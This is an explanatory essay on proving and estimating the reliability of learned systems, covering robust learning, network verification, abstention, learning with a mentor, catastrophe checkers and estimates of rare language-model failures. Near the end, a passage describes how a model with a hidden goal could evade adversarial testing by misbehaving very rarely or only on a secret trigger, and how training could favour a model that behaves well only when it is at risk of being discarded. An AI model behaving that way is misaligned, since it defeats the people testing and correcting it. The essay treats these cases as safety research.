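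Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, we can be 99.9 per cent confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the certified distance to about 3.8σ. A billion copies would extend it only to about 5.7σ. The certificate covers every change within that distance, but there is a small chance that it is false because of unlucky sampling.

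On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of test images against changes of size 0.5. Such a change, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image of the usual size, alters each value by about a third of a brightness step. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. Adding more noise usually makes the answers less accurate.

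### Learning a rule that holds throughout a neighbourhood

Verification and smoothing both check a network after training. Learning theorists have asked whether a learner can find a rule that is right not only on most inputs but on everything close to them. Let U(x) be the set of variants of an input x that the rule must handle, such as a prescription with one fact entered wrongly. Robust PAC learning requires that, with high probability over the sample,

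Pr over (x, y) from D [ h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ] ≤ ε

In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable in this sense, for any sets of variants, provided that some rule in the class makes no robust errors. However, some classes can be robustly learned only by an improper learner. A simplified version of their argument uses 600 inputs whose correct label is always yes, each with an unlimited supply of variants. For every way of choosing 300 of the inputs, the class contains a rule that labels everything yes except one secret variant of each chosen input. No two rules share a secret variant. The VC dimension is 1, because two secret variants of the same rule always receive the same label, and secret variants of two different rules are never both labeled no.

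Suppose the data consist only of the 300 inputs on which the target rule has no secret variants, all equally likely, and the learner has seen 100 of them. A proper learner must output a rule that fails on a variant of 300 of the 600 inputs. It can choose one that doesn't fail on variants of the 100 inputs it has seen, but it can't tell which of the other 500 ever occur. On average, 120 of the 300 inputs that do occur will have a variant on which the rule fails, which is a robust error of 40 per cent. An improper learner can take a majority vote among any three rules. At most one of them is wrong on any variant, so the vote is always right. With enough inputs, the same construction defeats proper learners at any sample size.

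Montasser and colleagues' general method also combines many rules by majority vote. Their bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and the theorem doesn't guarantee fast computation.

The definition assumes that every variant has the same correct label as the original, but a small change can alter the right answer. If an intruder is slightly closer, for example, the aircraft may need to turn. Pascale Gourdeau, Varun Kanade, Marta Kwiatkowska and James Worrell therefore compare the hypothesis with the target function on the changed input. They study inputs made of n yes/no facts and an adversary who can change a limited number of them. In 2019 they proved that, for uniformly distributed inputs, a polynomial number of examples is enough to robustly learn AND-formulas without negations when this limit grows no faster than log n, but not when it grows faster.

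For example, suppose there are 1,000 facts, the adversary can change up to 20 of them, and the target is an AND of 40 facts. Only about one input in a trillion satisfies the target, so a sample of a million will almost certainly contain only no-examples. A learner that always answers no has an ordinary error of about one in a trillion. But a random input already satisfies about half of the 40 conditions, and 56 per cent of the time the adversary can satisfy the rest with 20 changes or fewer, so the learner's robust error is 56 per cent.

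No other learner can avoid the problem. A second AND of 40 different facts would almost certainly produce the same sample. For about 81 per cent of inputs, the adversary can reach a point where the two formulas disagree, and any hypothesis is wrong about one of them at that point. Every hypothesis therefore has a robust error of at least 40 per cent for at least one of the two formulas.

If a learner must succeed under every distribution, an adversary can make it fail by changing a single fact in the input. Suppose two rules agree on an input x but disagree on z, which differs from x in one fact. If all the data are copies of x, the learner has no evidence about z, yet the adversary can change x to z every time. Nearly every class of rules contains such a pair.

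All of these guarantees take the worst case over variants but still average over x, the centre of each neighbourhood. A rule can have a robust error of one in a million and still be wrong throughout the neighbourhood of every input of some rare, dangerous kind. Checking a sample of centres has the same limitation. If a verifier proved that a network was right around each of 300 randomly drawn inputs, then by the rule of three, about 1 per cent of centres could still fail. Lowering that bound to one in a billion would take about 3 billion proofs. The ACAS Xu properties avoid this averaging because they specify the whole region of inputs directly.

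### What the property leaves out

A proof about a stated region doesn't cover inputs outside it. The third ACAS Xu property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It applies only when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder is flying at 960 or more. The distance between them shrinks by at least 1,940 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. The proof doesn't cover an intruder 2,000 feet away. The property also doesn't require a turn in the right direction, and even the strongest turn the system can advise, 3 degrees per second, would hardly help by then.

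The inputs are also sensor readings, which the proof takes as given. If the sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give advice that is correct for that distance but wrong for the actual one. Proving a property of a single piece of advice doesn't show that following a series of them will prevent a collision. To show that, Katz and colleagues hoped to combine their method with existing work on the aircraft's movements.

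Images make it harder still to state what the network should do. Nobody has a formula for exactly which grids of pixels show a runway. Many properties in VNN-COMP therefore require only that an answer stay the same when the pixels change slightly, and a network can meet that requirement while being consistently wrong. Another approach attaches an image generator to the network, so that a few numbers, such as an aircraft's position and heading, determine the whole picture. A verifier can then cover every value of those numbers, but its proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce.

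The competition also includes small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks every point in a box around the lists for several rewordings. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 433 of these properties and found violations of 647. A violation may not correspond to any real sentence, and the box may leave out some real rewordings.

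### Proofs about ordinary programs

Verification of conventional software has recently advanced much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that, on every input under 64 megabytes, each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has about 160 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

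The Russian site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. No person could read that much, but a program called Rocq checks every line, so the proofs don't depend on trusting Claude. Most network verifiers simply report that a property holds. Kaulen and colleagues describe proofs that another program could check as a longer-term goal for their competition. (A model can also supply a checkable proof for each separate answer, which avoids having to prove anything about the model as a whole.)

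Even large ordinary programs are easier to reason about than trained networks, because programmers write them in steps with a purpose, such as keeping an index within a list, and a proof can follow those steps. A trained network's weights come with no such explanation. "Never crashes" is also a useful requirement for almost any program, and the developers could get a precise version of it from existing tests. For a network that always returns five scores, the important question is whether the scores are right. Some programs do have a full written standard to meet. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression program, follows its published standard.

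Proofs about software still depend on how the machine is modelled and how the requirement is stated. Claude's proofs assume a simplified RISC-V processor and Linux environment, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs, partly because people use "formally verified" to mean very different things. An aviation regulator who hears that a network is "verified" would need to know which property the developer proved, over which inputs, and whether the proof has been checked.

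## A learner that can ask for help before an irreversible mistake

A verifier checks a rule after training and may find that it fails, whereas some learning methods rule out one kind of mistake in advance, on every input. Valiant's 1984 paper, which founded the field, required that the learned program never output yes when the correct answer is no. The program could output no when the correct answer was yes, but only on a small fraction of the yes-inputs.

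The literal-deleting algorithm for AND-formulas meets this requirement because it never deletes a condition of the true rule. It does so for each input separately, even if the sample was unlucky, the distribution has changed or an attacker chose the input. The rate of false negatives, however, is an average over inputs.

The guarantee is most useful when "yes" is the dangerous answer. In the pharmacy example, "yes" meant ringing the doctor, so the program never rang unnecessarily but could miss every child. Suppose the program instead decides which prescriptions a machine may dispense without the pharmacist, and the true rule is that the patient is an adult, takes no other drugs and has no recorded allergy. The same algorithm never approves a prescription that the pharmacist would have held back. If no child's prescription appeared among the yes-examples, the condition "adult" stays in the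 rule. Children's prescriptions, the rare case that was dangerous before, then go to the pharmacist and are only delayed.

*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) works out which classes allow this. In the 1984 model, the learner receives only yes-examples but may also choose inputs and ask for their labels. The paper proves that a class of rules over n yes/no facts is learnable exactly when any set of yes-examples, however large, can be certified with a number of questions that grows at most polynomially with n. The questions certify a set if their answers leave only rules that label every example in it yes. The learner then outputs yes wherever all the remaining rules do.

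Some very simple classes fail this test. One consists of the rule that labels every input "yes", together with every rule that labels exactly one input "no". Its VC dimension is 1, and a PAC learner needs fewer than 500 examples for 1 per cent error at 99 per cent confidence. But a learner that must avoid false positives can't safely label an input "yes" if it hasn't seen or asked about it, because that input might be the exception. If each input is described by twenty yes-or-no facts, there are 1,048,576 inputs to check.

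Halfspaces over yes/no facts have the same problem. For example, the rule "at least one of the twenty facts is true" is false for only one input. Halfspaces become learnable if the features are continuous measurements and the learner can ask about any point. In two dimensions, some triangle always encloses all the yes-examples and has its three corners inside the true halfspace. The learner finds such a triangle by asking about the corners of a few candidate triangles. A halfspace that contains the corners contains the whole triangle, so the learner can safely answer yes for any point inside it.

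### Answering "I don't know"

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) let a learned program answer "I don't know" as well as yes or no. They call a learner reliable if the program it produces is never wrong when it answers yes or no. A program that always abstained would meet this condition, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The guarantee of correctness therefore holds for every input, and only the limit on abstentions is an average over inputs.

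The method keeps a list, called a version space, of every candidate rule that fits the data. If all the candidates agree about an input, their answer must be right, because the true rule is one of them. If they disagree, the learner abstains. To keep the list short, a teacher breaks a complicated rule into steps and gives examples of one step at a time. Each step joins two facts or earlier results with AND or OR. The learner can then learn any small circuit built from these steps, even one that decrypts RSA messages, if the teacher knows the key.

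Rivest and Sloan's example is a taxpayer learning which relatives count as dependants. The program might abstain on an underage great-great-great-granddaughter when all the relatives between her and the taxpayer have died. It can also identify which step caused the abstention, so the learner can ask the teacher for more help with that step.

Rivest and Sloan assume that inputs come from a fixed distribution, while Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, let an adversary choose them. The learner either predicts or abstains, and it sees the true label after each abstention. With high probability it must make no mistakes, and the number of abstentions must be limited. For a finite class H with reliable labels, the version-space method abstains at most |H| − 1 times, because each abstention rules out at least one candidate. Their example is a bar where one patron starts fights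 and another prevents them. With twenty regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so the learner abstains at most 379 times and otherwise correctly predicts whether a fight will break out, although more than a million different groups could turn up.

Other classes require far more abstentions. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider rules that accept exactly one input. A learner that may make mistakes can answer no every time until it is wrong once, but one that may not make mistakes has to abstain on every new input until the accepted one appears, which can take 1,048,575 abstentions with twenty facts. According to Li and colleagues, a learner can learn AND-formulas over n facts with n + 1 mistakes, but without mistakes it may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. The dispensing machine avoids needing so many abstentions only because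 it is allowed to refuse wrongly.

Allowing a few mistakes greatly reduces the number of abstentions. The algorithm of Sayedi and colleagues abstains only when a sizeable minority of the candidates disagrees with the majority. Otherwise it follows the majority, so a mistake eliminates most of the candidates. If it is allowed k mistakes, it abstains at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) times. For the 3^20 AND-formulas over twenty facts, the bound is 118,098 abstentions with one mistake, 972 with three and 90 with nine. Accepting mistakes in order to abstain less may be reasonable for a spam filter, but not for a system whose first mistake could kill someone.

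*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) studies a learner that receives inputs from a fixed distribution mixed with inputs inserted by an adversary. The learner is not penalized for abstaining on the adversary's inputs. Even so, for some classes of VC dimension 1, any learner that doesn't know the distribution must make on the order of √T mistakes or √T unnecessary abstentions in T rounds. In a million rounds, that is about a thousand of one or the other, ignoring constants.

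### Two doors

When a learner acts on the world, a mistake can also remove the chance to do better later. Suppose a robot faces two unmarked doors. Behind one it earns a point every round forever, and behind the other it falls down a shaft and earns nothing more. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) discusses a version of this called the "Heaven or Hell problem".

If the robot could climb out and choose again, it would try both doors, lose at most one point and then keep to the better door. Its average regret over T rounds would be at most 1/T. But if the choice is final, any method of choosing has at least an even chance of picking the shaft under one of the two arrangements. The expected total regret under that arrangement is at least T/2, so the average is at least 1/2 however long the robot runs.

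Ordinary regret bounds rely on assumptions that rule out irreversible mistakes. Liaw and Plaut explain that the theory usually assumes that losses are bounded, that the environment resets after each attempt, or that the learner can get from any state to any other. A learner can then try everything, because later gains make up for early losses. A total regret of √T over T rounds is then a good result, because the average per round tends to zero. Over a million rounds, however, it permits losses equivalent to 1,000 complete failures.

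### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace trial and error with a mentor. In each of T rounds, the agent observes an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving every round is therefore the product

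μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The aim is for this total, not merely the average per round, to approach zero as T grows. A thousand actions with a 1 per cent risk each leave a survival chance of about 1 in 23,000, even if the other 999,000 rounds are perfectly safe.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because surviving a risky action doesn't reveal how risky it was. It learns only from the mentor, whom it must ask less and less often, so it needs a way to apply an answer to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent, given input x, copies what the mentor did on x′, its chance of survival in that round differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

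This assumption is not enough by itself. They prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. In the proof, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. The other action is slightly dangerous, especially near the middle of the section.

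Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. Each wrong action has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough, in one of two senses:

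- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts labels one at a time. The adversary may then choose any inputs.
- The class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are σ-smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

Thresholds on a continuous scale satisfy only the second condition, because an adversary who keeps choosing midpoints can force a mistake every time.

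Let d be the dimension of the class, n the number of coordinates in an input and D the greatest distance between two inputs. For a choice between two actions, the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues has

regret of order (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + D^n)

where σ drops out under the first condition. For a million rounds, the powers of T alone give:

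| Coordinates, n | Factor in the regret | Factor in the number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 534,000 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 845,000 |

With twenty coordinates, the regret factor falls to 0.01 only after 10^82 rounds. Running time is another obstacle, because the algorithm tracks a set of candidate policies that could number about 10^56 with one coordinate, a million rounds and a VC dimension of ten.

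### Why the agent asks about unfamiliar inputs

The algorithm has two parts. The first, a standard method called Hedge, gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor in some randomly chosen rounds to keep the weights accurate, and proposes an action in the others. The second part checks each proposed action before the algorithm takes it, by finding the closest earlier input on which the mentor chose that action. If that input is too far from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor for help.

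Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, but any one of them might be fatal. The distance check limits the danger of each one, because an action the mentor took on a nearby input is almost as safe as the mentor's choice on the current input. With one coordinate and a million rounds, the algorithm asks at random in one round in ten and treats an input as unfamiliar if the closest match is more than 1/10,000 away. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Hedge leaves about 100 wrong actions. Each adds at most L/10,000 to the risk, so the total is at most about 1 per cent if L is 1.

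Without an assumption such as local generalization, a single wrong action could be fatal on any input, however familiar. Plaut and colleagues show that the problem is then impossible to solve, even with smooth inputs and finite VC dimension.

Regret compares the agent with the mentor, so if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, low regret offers little protection. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the system. The mentor also has to be available. Suppose a flight controller whose input is a single number may add at most 10^−9 per hour to the pilot's own risk. At ten inputs a second, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm would meet this limit on average over about 400,000 hours. During that time it would ask the pilot about 300 million questions, or one every five seconds, so it would save the pilot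 little work.

### Lasting consequences and absent mentors

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore consider an agent that must also earn rewards, in a world where each action affects what happens next. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts in the same place, and each faces the consequences of its own actions. Some earlier definitions of regret compared the two only from the agent's current position, so a robot that had fallen down the shaft incurred no further regret, because the mentor could do no better from there.

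Under the stricter comparison, they prove that regret and the number of questions can both grow more slowly than T, without resets and with infinitely many possible situations. They still assume local generalization and a policy class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Two results from 2019, one by Kosoy and one by Maillard and colleagues, also used outside help, but only for a finite number of situations, and their regret bounds grow in proportion to that number.

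Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor. Their agent either follows a ready-made policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the policy earns a positive payoff on the most familiar input and that its payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

The agent needs to be cautious because always following the policy in the first round can lead to infinite expected regret if the average distance of an input from the familiar one is infinite. But caution can't help the agent learn if every input is very far away. The policy might then be good on all of them or disastrous on all of them, and the agent can't find out which without taking the risk. The algorithm therefore experiments only in a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops where the evidence already shows harm. The size of the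 region depends on the planned number of rounds. The algorithm's average regret tends to zero when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. But this result assumes that the agent can safely abstain, and an aircraft in flight can't simply do nothing.

### Allowing catastrophes in a simulator

A learner could also make its fatal mistakes where they do no damage, by trying several policies in a simulator or by proposing actions for people to judge instead of taking them. It then puts one policy to use. Choosing a policy this way is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the option it picked. The AI researcher Paul Christiano earlier discussed the general problem of learning with catastrophes.

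A policy's score is its ordinary reward minus C/τ, where C is its probability of catastrophe and τ is the highest tolerable probability, so a risk equal to τ lowers the score by one point. If the simulator samples inputs at their real-world frequencies, catastrophes are too rare to learn from. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a catastrophe for each policy.

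The solution is to simulate suspected dangers far more often and reduce the penalties to compensate. If landings with a dead engine make up one in a million real landings and half the simulated ones, the penalty for a crash in one of those simulations is multiplied by two millionths. The learner also caps the penalty. The number of trials then depends on how badly the designers might have underestimated a danger, not on τ. Suppose the designers underestimate each kind of input's share of catastrophes by at most a factor of ten, and at least one policy is completely safe. With rewards of at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 99 per cent confidence, each policy needs on the order of 66,000 trials, ignoring constants, even if τ is one in a trillion.

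In a related method, an adversary can choose the inputs, and the learner decides in each round whether to practise or act. The number of practice rounds and the regret both grow like T^(5/6), whatever the value of τ. The learner needs estimates of how often to check for catastrophes. None of these estimates can be too low, and their total can't be much too high.

The factor of ten is a strong assumption. If the designers never thought of some danger, the simulator may not produce it at all, and no finite factor is large enough. The chosen policy could then fail every time that danger arises. The designers are unlikely to discover the omission from real data, because the missing dangers are rare there too. The simulator must also show the right consequences. A very capable AI system might also find a way to act outside the simulator, where the catastrophes would be real.

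### Taking the worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose checking each action just before it happens. The checker has a list of theories about how the world works and updates their probabilities as data arrive. Each theory gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm, and the checker blocks the action if a bound based on these probabilities is too high.

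They compare the theories to a committee of wise people whose views all fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, whereas the most pessimistic member's estimate can't be lower than the true risk. Since real theories are not equally plausible, Bengio and colleagues choose the one with the highest value of

probability of the theory given the data × probability of harm under the theory

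and use its harm probability as the bound. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 |
| C | 1% | 30% | 0.0030 |

The checker chooses B, so its bound is 5 per cent, while the average over the three is 0.84 per cent. The bound holds if A or B is true, but if C is true, the real risk is six times the bound.

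The bound always holds once the true theory is the most probable one. The true theory is then at least as probable as the chosen theory, and its product can't be larger, so its harm probability can't be higher. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually becomes the most probable and remains so if the observations are independent and the theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. They don't say how many observations this takes, so a developer doesn't know when the guarantee begins, as with the exponential rate for finite classes.

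Another rule works from the first observation, even if the data are not independent. By a standard inequality, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the prior is one in a thousand and δ is 1 per cent, the checker can take the highest harm probability among all theories whose own probability is still above one in 100,000. With at least 99 per cent probability, this figure will be an upper bound on the true harm probability in every round. The rule requires a lower limit on the true theory's prior, and a smaller limit makes the bound more cautious.

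The main drawback is that the checker may block too much. Suppose one theory agrees with the truth except that it predicts disaster whenever an aircraft lands in a certain kind of crosswind. If no flight has landed in such a wind, the data can't count against the theory, and the checker blocks the landing. That may be sensible for an experiment that can wait, but a pilot short of fuel can't put off landing.

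If the true theory is not on the list, the guarantee does not apply. With independent data, the probabilities then typically concentrate on the theories that fit best on average. One of these can predict ordinary flights very well but be wrong about what happens when an engine fails, and more data of the same kind may only make the checker more confident in that theory.

A mentor's safety is easier to investigate because pilots and doctors have track records, but it takes a very long record to show that one is almost never wrong. Developers can compare a simulator with reality in common situations, but rarely in dangerous ones. No amount of data can show that a list of theories is complete. If a capable mentor is available, a developer could use the checker to decide when to ask for help. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary question instead of blocking the action.

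## Rare harmful outputs of a language model

A language model may receive far more prompts than any mentor could review. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that models in public use process billions of queries a day, while test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in ten million. At a billion queries a day, it would give about a hundred dangerous answers daily, but a test of 10,000 queries would miss the problem 99.9 per cent of the time.

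### When one failure is too many

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues that good average performance on the training distribution isn't enough for a powerful AI system, because a single failure could quickly do irreversible damage. The system may fail on inputs unlike its training data, or fail on familiar inputs so rarely that training doesn't reveal the problem. Christiano worries more about a system that stays competent but works towards a goal its developers did not intend than about one that behaves erratically in a strange situation.

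Christiano's definition of "learning with catastrophes" turns this concern into a learning problem. A learner acts in a series of episodes, and each produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the learner observed and did. An oracle, such as a human reviewer, can tell whether a transcript is catastrophic. During training the learner may consult the oracle about any transcript, even an invented one, but there is no time to consult it in a real episode. The learner has two aims:

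- It should have as small a probability as possible of ever producing a catastrophic transcript.
- If no catastrophe occurs, it should earn about as much reward as the best policy in some class that never acts catastrophically.

The second aim is an ordinary regret guarantee that compares the learner only with policies that avoid catastrophe in every environment. This restriction is worst-case over environments. Some environments produce a disaster no matter what the learner does, so no policy would qualify unless the oracle judged the learner's decisions as well as the outcome.

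With unlimited access to the oracle, the problem is easy in principle. Before each episode, the learner tries its current policy in every possible environment, adds any catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until none are left. This is impractical because the number of environments is exponentially large. Adversarial training instead uses an adversary, either a person or a program, to look for failures to train on. It protects against the failures the adversary can find, and perhaps against similar ones.

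Many systems don't need this much protection. In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), Christiano explains that a learner that keeps receiving feedback can have a limit on its total mistakes, even if new kinds of input keep appearing. If staff check a random 1 per cent of its decisions, they correct about one bad decision in 100, so a limit of ten corrected mistakes allows about a thousand bad decisions. If each is a clumsy translation that costs a dollar to fix, continual retraining is sensible. Christiano thinks the evidence so far is consistent with neural networks achieving this kind of regret bound in practice.

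The limit no longer applies if the developer stops training and releases a fixed version. It also doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. If one of the thousand bad decisions disables the process meant to correct the system, the system gets no more feedback. Errors may even be concentrated at the worst moments, because training that keeps whatever performs well could select a model that performs well only when it would otherwise be discarded.

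### Searching for failures in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried adversarial training on a harmless substitute for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, which counted as a "catastrophe" if a character got hurt in it. A separate classifier scored each proposal for injury, and the system discarded any that scored above a threshold.

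The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then looked for injuries that it failed to recognize. They started by writing examples by hand, which the team paraphrased with another language model, and later used a tool that suggested changes. After each round, the team added the failures to the training data, removed the same number of ordinary examples, and trained a new classifier. This meant that any improvement came from the kind of data, not the amount.

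| Measure | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary test data | 2 | 2 |

Failures therefore became about twice as hard to find but did not disappear. The remaining ones seemed somewhat milder, although this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. Members of the team also found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently.

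The test in the bottom row of the table was too small to show whether adversarial training made the classifier more reliable on ordinary stories, even if the improvement was large. With two misses, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.26 per cent on the miss rate, or one injury in 390. If training had cut the true miss rate to a tenth, the expected number of misses would have fallen from two to 0.2, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

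The low miss rate came mostly from a very strict threshold. The final system rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2 per cent, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Raters still liked the sentences that passed almost as much as unfiltered ones. This result is useful for stories, where there is always another harmless sentence to choose, but the team did not test it on other tasks. Ziegler told Filan in the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes.

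Ziegler also describes how a model with a hidden goal could escape this kind of search by misbehaving at random, but so rarely that the first failure would probably come only after release, when people use the model far more. In a more extreme example from Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. An adversary can't produce that prompt, for the same reason Eve can't work out Alice's key.

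### Estimating a probability without finding an example

Someone who can't find a failure may still be able to estimate how likely one is. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating the adversary's search as a distribution D over inputs and estimating

Pr over x from D [ C(M(x)) = 1 ]

where M is the model and C is a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic output.

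In a simple example from satisfiability, a formula has 100 clauses, each an OR of three different variables or their negations. A random assignment makes each clause true with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, a random assignment would satisfy the whole formula with probability (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. This estimate requires no search for a satisfying assignment, but it can be far off if the clauses share variables. For example, if most variables appear mainly without a negation, the clauses tend to be true together and the estimate is too low.

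Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They counted an output as "harmful" if the model's top choice for the next token was a particular target token. They drew the inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and chose each token of an input independently. They ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs to approximate the true probabilities. They then selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

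Ordinary sampling is almost useless for estimating the probability of a harmful output when that probability is far below 1/n, where n is the number of inputs sampled. The sample nearly always produces no harmful outputs, so the estimate is zero whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model produces the target only when each of five positions in the input contains a certain token, and each token has a probability of one in ten. The event then has probability 10^−5, and 65,536 ordinary samples would contain it 0.66 times on average. If the sampler raises each of the five probabilities to one half, the event occurs in one sample in 32, or about 2,048 times. Each occurrence was (0.1/0.5)^5 = 0.00032 times as likely under the original distribution,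 so it counts as 0.00032 of an occurrence. The estimate is 0.00032/32, which equals the true probability of 10^−5.

Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, to decide which tokens to make more common. Treating each position separately worked better on the smaller models, while allowing for combinations of tokens worked better on the larger ones.

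The alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't require the event to occur. It runs the model on random inputs, records the numbers inside the network just before the output, fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The best version splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. Using all 65,536 runs this way would give about 4.3 billion artificial records. This works if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, especially at their extremes.

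Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. The score that Wu and Hilton used for an estimate q of a true probability p was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the score treats underestimates as the more serious error.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples of the event, which is sometimes impossible in practice. For example, if a model outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as 2^−256 by treating the hash as random. Developers could also train the model to lower the estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training again,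 since the training signal comes from failures that someone has already found.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues use a different kind of evidence, the probability that a query produces a certain behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a query 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Even when no query in a test set produced the behaviour, elicitation probabilities can show how likely each query was to produce it.

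To extrapolate, they rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel for the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is the elicitation probability. Far enough into a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is a straight line in ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln p, for the most dangerous query expected, by the same factor.

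Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01 per cent, and the highest is 1 per cent. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 4.61, so a tenfold increase in queries halves −ln p, which is the same as taking the square root of p. Continuing the line gives:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
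| 1,000 (measured) | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 32% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 56% |

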